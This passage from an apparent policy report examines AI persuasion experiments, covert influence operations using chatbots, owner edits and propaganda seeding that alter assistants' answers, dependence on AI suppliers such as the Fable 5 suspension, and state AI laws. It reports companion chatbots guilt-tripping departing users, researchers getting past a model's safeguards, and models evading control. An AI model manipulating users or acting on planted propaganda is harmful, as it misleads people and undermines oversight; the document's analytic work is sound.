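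An AI assistant can combine all of these. If residents ask it about the quarry, the assistant's owner controls one of their sources of information, and the assistant can also argue with each resident individually. A test of the model would measure how well it argues, but not how many residents consult it or who can change its instructions.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of leading AI models with that of increasingly skilled people in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint first released in June 2026. Across four experiments, AI and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

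Three of the experiments concerned opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics, and the effects below are relative to that group.

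| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well placed to win. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

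AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests AI might lose much of its lead in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once, but the experiments didn't test speech.

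The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more. The preprint's original summary described AI as nearly three times as effective, but the ratio of these figures is about 3.2. Participants were deciding whether to give away part of a pound they had just received, so the result may not apply to a large donation or a vote.

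Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

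A single conversation with AI can leave a small but lasting change in what a person believes. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect, which matters for assistants that people consult every day.

### What makes a model persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, helps explain who could obtain this ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults.

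Larger models were more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing in training would add only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had changed the later stages of training. Telling a model just to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to rely on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average, so the study gives little support to the popular fear of messages tailored to each voter.

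The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's opinion. At each turn in a conversation, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and the second chose the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A limit on training compute would not cover a model that small, and a propagandist who downloads it can avoid the safeguards on commercial chatbots.

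More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. In a separate test, a model instructed to make things up made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. One plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model that has to supply many facts runs out of true ones.

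However, listeners may not be able to tell when a model's claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, the proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether participants thought their partner had lied. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can therefore use a persuasive model with little risk that the listener will notice.

### How many people do influence operations reach?

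An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for such manipulation is documented but not widespread. Later reports added many cases, most of them small.

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Higher categories indicate wider exposure and impact. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated eight of them: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement.

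Some of these operations produced a great deal of material. Anthropic traced one to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts posted comments to promote them, but few real people responded. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural voters. Anthropic found no evidence that these spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

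AI can produce fake engagement just as easily. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments on them, so that the accounts seemed to be having a real discussion.

In the Category Four operation, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. AI made the station cheaper to run, but the station already had an audience.

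Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes something close to a natural experiment in an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network. An operator generated seven posts with one prompt and published them through six accounts on X. The most popular post got over 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. The largest account had more than 600,000 followers and the smallest had 827. Because all the posts came from the same prompt, differences in the writing are unlikely to explain such a large gap in views. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise concludes that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

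In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed the most successful influence operation yet. Russian operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report on one of these events, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

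OpenAI put this campaign in Category Five, the first it had rated so highly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The campaign also ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russia. But the campaign is weak evidence that AI made the operation more effective. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and they asked it to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. The Peruvian deception relied on impersonation, which would have worked just as well if a person had written the letters.

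AI was probably more useful to an Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed at the same time. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. Good writing can help persuade an editor to publish propaganda, which then reaches the outlet's readers. OpenAI found that operations placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts.

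All these figures have limitations. Developers see misuse of their own products, but they lose sight of the material once someone posts it elsewhere, and they can't see operators who run downloaded models. They also have a commercial interest in presenting themselves as vigilant and the harm as contained. Outside researchers provide some check. The Council on Foreign Relations also judged that another Russian campaign, which OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, had modest reach, although its account draws on OpenAI's findings.

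View counts are an imperfect guide too. Anthropic found a platform in Malaysia built to inflate them, along with a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Even a genuine view shows only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

Still, the overall pattern has held through two years of rapidly improving models. In its first report on the subject, which Michigan Public (2024) covered, OpenAI had already found that AI helped operators write more and make fewer mistakes but did not win them large audiences.

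### From one conversation to a whole population

A simple formula shows why a very persuasive model can have so little effect on a country:

average change in opinion = share of people reached × change per person × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets 1% of a country's adults to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot as persuasive as the ones in the experiments. The chatbot changes their opinions by 12.9 points, so the national average moves by about 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, only 0.02 points remain several months later.

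Suppose that half of all adults use the same AI assistant, and its owner changes its answers in a way that moves their opinions by one point. The national average moves by 0.5 points, almost four times the campaign's immediate effect, although the assistant is far less persuasive.

Neither result amounts to control. The changes are measured in points on a scale of agreement, not shares of the vote, and only some of the people whose views shift slightly will act differently. A change of this size is worth worrying about because it could decide a close referendum, but most people would still believe what they believed before.

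Even reaching 1% of adults would be difficult. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss an issue, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long, attentive conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They add that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. Reach is less of a problem for fraudsters and recruiters, who can succeed by convincing a few people.

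Opponents can use the same models. If both sides of the quarry vote have equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same residents, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, because those companies can decide which positions people may use the models to argue for. If the supplier let people use its model to argue for the quarry but not against it, equal access would not protect the quarry's opponents.

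### Changing what an assistant tells people

An assistant's owner can change its answers by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts.

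That edit took effect across a large social network without any fake accounts or paid advertising. But users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. If the edit had changed only the emphasis of answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

Outsiders can try to influence an assistant's answers less directly, by publishing material online that developers may include in training data or that the assistant may find in a search. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda, is the best-known suspected case. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

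Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review put different questions to four chatbots and got a much lower figure, about 5%. They found that the chatbots mostly cited the network on obscure topics with few better sources. These citations seem to result more from a lack of reliable information than from propagandists gaining control of the chatbots, though a propagandist could exploit such gaps deliberately.

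The French agency's articles may have had a similar use. Anthropic found that the agency designed them to raise its sites' rankings in search engines, which could also help an assistant that searches the web find them. Anthropic doesn't report that any assistant repeated them.

These cases show that an assistant's answers can change, but they don't show whether its users' opinions changed too. Both studies of the Pravda network measured only what chatbots wrote. The experiments on persuasion suggest that opinions could change, but in those the model openly argued for a position. A slanted answer to a factual question might have less effect because it contains less argument, or more effect because the user isn't expecting an argument.

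An AI assistant's owners have a large advantage over outsiders trying to influence its answers, who must compete with every other source on the subject and can lose their influence if the developer blocks their websites. Independent researchers could make owners' covert changes easier to detect by asking each assistant the same political questions every week and publishing the answers. This would work less well if an assistant adjusted its answers to each user, because the researchers would see only the answers it gave them.

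### Can persuasion have a threshold?

Some developers and regulators already list harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, but there is a serious objection to giving it a capability threshold. Persuasion is part of ordinary speech. The skill that raised money for Save the Children would also help a fraudster with a fake charity, and a model that couldn't argue would be of little use to a lawyer or a student preparing for a debate. The harm is also diffuse. An assessor can describe the release of a pathogen as an event to prevent, but there may be no single moment when many small changes of opinion become a catastrophe.

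One reply is that researchers can measure persuasion by its effects, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers did. They can also try to separate manipulation from honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how far a model changed what participants believed and did (efficacy) and how readily it used manipulative techniques (propensity). Some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. The tests expand on those Google reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model, so at least one large developer already measures manipulation in this way.

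This answers the claim that nobody can measure persuasion, but only for individual conversations. A common rule of thumb for experiments with two groups shows how much harder it is to measure the effect on a country:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers need about 87 people in each group to detect an effect of 12.9 points, but about 850,000 in each to detect the campaign's national effect of 0.13 points. A company that owns an AI assistant could detect a one-point change among its users with 14,400 in each group, which is easy if it has millions of users. Outside researchers would struggle to run the same experiment without the company's help.

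Developers also have to decide what to do when a model crosses the threshold. "More persuasive than expert humans" is a clear and measurable standard, and several models have already met it in text conversations. If developers had used it to decide whether to release a model, they would have withheld systems that have not, on present evidence, given anyone control over public opinion. Withholding them would also have achieved little, because a propagandist can make a small downloadable model considerably more persuasive.

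A persuasion threshold makes more sense as a trigger for cheaper safeguards. A developer whose model crosses it could check the accuracy of the model's political claims, look for customers who run large numbers of fake accounts, and have the model refuse to impersonate real people. These measures address deception and scale, which distinguish an influence operation from an ordinary campaign better than persuasiveness does.

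A regulator could instead set a threshold for assistants based on their number of users. The owner of an assistant above the threshold might have to publish the system prompt, keep a record of changes and let independent researchers test the answers. The regulator could apply this rule without deciding which arguments are manipulative, and it would cover an assistant that half the country consults even if its arguments were weak.

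## When does dependence on AI become a means of harm?

When people can no longer manage without an AI system, whoever controls it has power over them. Companies and governments can clearly cut people off. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for every customer worldwide. There is much less evidence that anyone has used this power to harm people deliberately. The harm it could do depends mostly on how long the victims would need to find a replacement.

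### How reliance turns into power

Suppose a county ambulance service buys an AI system that decides which ambulance to send to each call. The system is faster than the dispatchers, so the service cancels its old software and stops replacing dispatchers who retire. Two years later, the few who remain have hardly ever had to choose an ambulance themselves. The service could still return to its old way of working, but not quickly.

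The supplier can now withhold the system, degrade it or set conditions for its use. It could threaten to switch the system off unless the county pays five times as much or hands over patient records. A hacker who broke into the supplier's network, or a government with legal authority over the company, could make the same threat. Making the threat is often more useful than carrying it out, because a county that has lost the system will replace it, and the supplier will then lose its power over the county.

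A degraded system can be harder to deal with than a missing one. If the supplier made the system slightly slower to send help to one town, an experienced dispatcher might spot the pattern, but a dispatcher who was out of practice probably wouldn't.

A supplier that extorts the county is misusing the system. If the dispatchers merely lose their skills, nobody is misusing it, although patients could still die during an outage. But the loss of skill makes the extortion possible, so an assessor who looks only for people with bad intentions will start looking too late. A steep price rise is less clear, because suppliers often charge as much as customers will pay. It becomes misuse only if the supplier intends harm or uses the prospect of harm to force the customer to agree.

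Dependence on AI can become a means of harm in the same way for individuals, organisations and states, but they need different things to end that dependence. A person may have to relearn a skill or give up a source of comfort. An organisation needs trained staff and compatible software, and a state may need its own AI companies, data centres and electricity.

### Attachment, judgement and skill

People can become emotionally reliant on chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people who exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long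 to spend, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more.

Strong attachment seems to be uncommon. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate is rough, because small changes in how OpenAI identifies such rare conversations can change the figure a lot.

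Users can also let a chatbot make their judgements for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and apparently sent them word for word.

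The transcripts show only the potential for harm, since the researchers couldn't find out what happened to users next. But users rated these conversations higher than others. A company that trained its chatbot to please users could therefore unintentionally encourage them to give up their judgement.

None of these figures measures exploitation. The closest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real farewells on popular apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with manipulative messages, for example by making users feel guilty about leaving. Experiments confirmed that such messages keep people talking. The companies may profit from this, but the study doesn't establish whether anyone designed the chatbots to manipulate users.

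Professionals may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. But if the loss of skill is real, a hospital that lost its AI would do worse than it did before it bought the system.

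### Two days or ninety

The harm from losing access to an AI system depends heavily on how long it takes to switch to another. A hypothetical service that loses $2 million for each day without its AI system would lose $4 million if it could switch in two days, but $180 million if switching took 90 days.

The model's capability is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone can't distinguish them. An assessor would have to examine the service's contracts, staff and software, and preferably ask it to practise switching. A list of dangerous materials wouldn't help either, because the harm to the service comes from losing something useful.

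The switching time also limits how much a supplier can demand. A service that can switch suppliers in two days has little reason to pay more than $4 million to avoid losing access, while one that needs 90 days might pay almost $180 million.

Suppose the slower service could cut its switching time to two days by keeping a tested alternative ready for $10 million a year. This would save it $176 million if it lost access, so the alternative is worth paying for if the yearly chance of losing access is above about 5.7%. A manager who put the chance at 1% would reasonably decide against it. However, the manager's accounts may leave out losses to other people, such as patients waiting for an ambulance, which is a good argument for requiring essential services to keep a backup.

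*Total Recall*, from the analyst firm Forrester, advises companies to list every process that relies on a single model, build software that can redirect work to another provider, and test the alternatives before they need them. One company's test may still be too optimistic, because the alternative provider may not have enough computing capacity if thousands of customers switch to it on the same day.

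### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the company received an export control order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

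Anthropic is the main source for what the order said and why the government issued it, and it had an interest in presenting the order as excessive. But an American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws.

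The case is strong evidence that a government can switch off a commercial model without notice, but weak evidence about dependence. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have reorganised their work around it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The company's announcements don't include how many customers switched or how quickly.

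Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and to share more information about misuse, though it was already doing some of this. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Customers had no say in the withdrawal or in the slightly tighter restrictions that followed.

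None of this makes the order misuse, because the available evidence indicates that officials were trying to prevent cyberattacks. The order was an input control on the model itself, but it also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to defend computer networks.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

Cursor is a popular tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. In August 2026, SpaceX finished buying the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026, Reuters). On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then.

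OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had violated contracts. Musk also owns a rival AI developer, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the decision as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI could have had both motives.

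The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December, it agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to include its most advanced models. The agreement adds stronger protections for how people use OpenAI's models and their output, but Mint's *OpenAI reverses Grok Build (formerly Cursor) access cutoff plan after new deal* says the companies have released few details.

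OpenAI may have used the threat to get these protections, or it may have decided that it needed Cursor's customers. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for. If that is right, each company depended on the other, and carrying out the threat would have cost OpenAI revenue.

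Cursor's users were also less dependent than the headlines implied. They could have chosen models from other companies or kept using OpenAI's through their own accounts. Since they never had to switch, the case doesn't show how long switching would have taken.

It does show the value of notice. OpenAI offered 76 days, the most its contract allowed. It usually gives six months when it retires a widely available model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 11 June that GPT-5 would stop accepting requests from customers' software on 11 December. The table applies each notice period to the invented service that loses $2 million a day. It assumes that the service starts looking for a replacement as soon as it receives notice, and that the Cursor cut-off went ahead as planned.

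| Withdrawal | Notice | Loss if switching takes 2 days | Loss if switching takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, restored after about 18 days | None | $4 million | $36 million |
| OpenAI models in Cursor, as planned | 76 days | None | $28 million |
| GPT-5 | Six months | None | None |

The slower service's loss in the first row is only $36 million because Fable 5 came back before the service could finish switching. Nobody knew on 12 June that it would return so soon. A service that expected a quick return and waited would have been in serious trouble if the order had lasted a year.

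### When a state controls the supplier

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how states can exploit economic networks. Many networks run through a few central hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012, under American pressure, the EU had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

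The Fable 5 order is a clear case of a government using an AI company as a chokepoint, even if its purpose was defensive. The panopticon effect is also possible, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and a government that could demand such records would learn a lot about what foreign companies were working on.

A hospital can change its AI model on its own, whereas a bank can't usefully leave SWIFT unless the banks it deals with leave too. This difference should make AI a weaker chokepoint. But a hospital that moves from one American supplier to another solves only its problem with the first supplier. It remains exposed to the US government, and its country is as dependent as before.

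This is roughly Europe's position. The EU depends on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Dada's opinion article *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5% and America's at more than 75%.

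European researchers saw the Fable 5 suspension as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

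The threats would probably matter more than the contracts. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the company had to obey the order. Dada proposes that countries with something the AI industry needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips, bargain for access together. Cutting them off could then harm the United States too, just as OpenAI's and SpaceX's reliance on each other may have made a cut-off harmful to both companies in the Cursor dispute. Building that leverage would take years, though, and the countries might not stay united once one of them received a good offer.

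Downloadable models offer more immediate protection. The best of them were only about four to seven months behind closed models in cyber tests, so a country that lost access to American systems could fall back on models that no foreign government could switch off. It would still need computers to run them and people who knew how to use them. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warns against assuming that companies will keep releasing such models.

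European companies mostly still buy from American suppliers because they think the products are better. That can be sensible for each company even if it leaves their countries exposed, since no single purchase has much effect on a government's bargaining position.

### Harm that nobody intends

Dependence can also cause harm even if no supplier or government exploits it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. In the decisive case, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

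These definitions concern existential catastrophes, which are far worse than anything a county ambulance service could suffer, but the contrast between them is useful for smaller harms too. A system is withdrawn suddenly, while the loss of skills that makes the withdrawal dangerous may take years. An assessor who considered only one of these would underestimate the damage.

One objection is that an existential catastrophe must be decisive by definition. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum. The accumulative case also ends with a sudden collapse, so the two sides could agree about the final moment but would still disagree about where to look for the cause. If Kasirzadeh is right, a government that prepared only for superintelligence would miss years of smaller warnings.

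A more serious difficulty is that the accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. It depends on critical thresholds, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating them to other work. Disruptions can also make a society stronger if people respond to them. The Fable 5 suspension, for example, may have led some companies to arrange the backups they would need in a longer suspension. Unless researchers can measure resilience directly, they will struggle to tell a society approaching collapse from one that has had several unrelated problems and recovered from all of them.

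Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to take part. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over more of this work, a refusal matters less, and institutions have less reason to consider what people want. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in others, for instance if companies with few human workers use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently remove humanity's influence over its own future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

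Critics can reply that work isn't people's only source of influence. Pensioners don't work, but politicians pay close attention to them because they vote and own property. If people kept their votes and owned part of the AI companies, they might keep control without having to work. They could also use AI advisers to notice threats to their interests and organise against them.

These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they assume that legal rights would last. Pensioners live in states that still need workers, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether voting rights survive when the state needs almost nobody's labour. Competition could also put a company or country at a disadvantage if it kept people in charge and its rivals didn't.

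Gradual disempowerment isn't misuse, but it could make misuse easier, because a ruler can ignore the public more easily once strikes and resignations no longer have much effect.

### How experts rank overreliance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 20th for severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

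Different people answered the two questions. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone could choose from the whole list of concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside their own field may stand out more to experts, or that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The ranks may also exaggerate small differences, because the five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

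The low severity rank is a poor reason to neglect dependence. Skills and influence may take longer than five years to disappear, so the survey's time limit favours risks of sudden disaster. The experts also answered before the Fable 5 suspension. A respondent who feared that companies would exploit people's dependence might have counted that fear under "power centralization", the concentration of power among those who own or have access to powerful AI. Experts ranked that risk fourth for severity and gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The rank and the probability are averages of personal judgements.

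For most of the 24 risks, the experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for protecting them. Dependence gives developers and governments a conflict of interest, because they can also cut people off from AI. A rule requiring suppliers to give six months' notice before cutting off a hospital would protect the hospital from its supplier, but a government that wanted to cut the hospital off could suspend the rule.

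## Which harms do laws and company policies cover?

Three American states now have laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three cover help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They cover cyberattacks only when the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, so they don't cover an attack that a person directs against a water utility. The European Union's rules are broader, and company policies fall between the two. None of these laws or policies clearly covers a supplier that exploits other people's dependence on its AI.

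These laws add to ordinary criminal law. Someone who hacks a water company commits a crime in most countries, whether or not they use AI. The AI laws determine what a developer has to look for before anyone is hurt and what it has to report afterwards. If they leave out a harm, prosecutors can still charge the person who causes it, but the AI laws don't require the developer to check whether its model makes that harm easier to cause.

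### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but gives developers another year before they must publish safety frameworks.

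The amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "catastrophic risk" in almost exactly the same words as the other two. Under all three laws, the risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

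- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the item on weapons clearly concerns people who use a model as a tool. A model that evades control is a different problem from misuse, and the item on cyberattacks applies only if the model acts with little human involvement. These states have therefore adopted the weapons-focused approach to misuse.

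Computing power determines which models the laws apply to. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework in which it sets its own capability thresholds and describes what it will do when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In California, the developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as one.

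The definitions leave gaps even for biological weapons. A tool that only designs proteins isn't general-purpose, so the laws don't apply to it however much computing power its developer used. The laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). This resembles a test of marginal risk, and the baseline is a good one because a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. But a developer could argue that its model's laboratory advice is all in textbooks, even if beginners do much better with the model than with the textbooks. The outcome might depend on whether a court regards that advice as "information" or as "expert-level assistance".

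### When a person directs the attack

Suppose two people each use an AI system to help them poison a town's water. One gets expert-level help making a chemical weapon to put in the reservoir, and the other gets help hacking the pumps that add chlorine. Each seriously injures 60 people. The state definitions cover the chemical weapon but not the hacking, because a person directed the hacking, unless a court would count the town's own chlorine as a chemical weapon.

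It is unclear how much supervision counts as "meaningful". In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but people were still running the campaign. An attack may fall within the definition if the attacker gives one instruction and leaves the AI to work alone, but not if the attacker checks every step. This is odd, because careful supervision probably makes an attack more likely to succeed.

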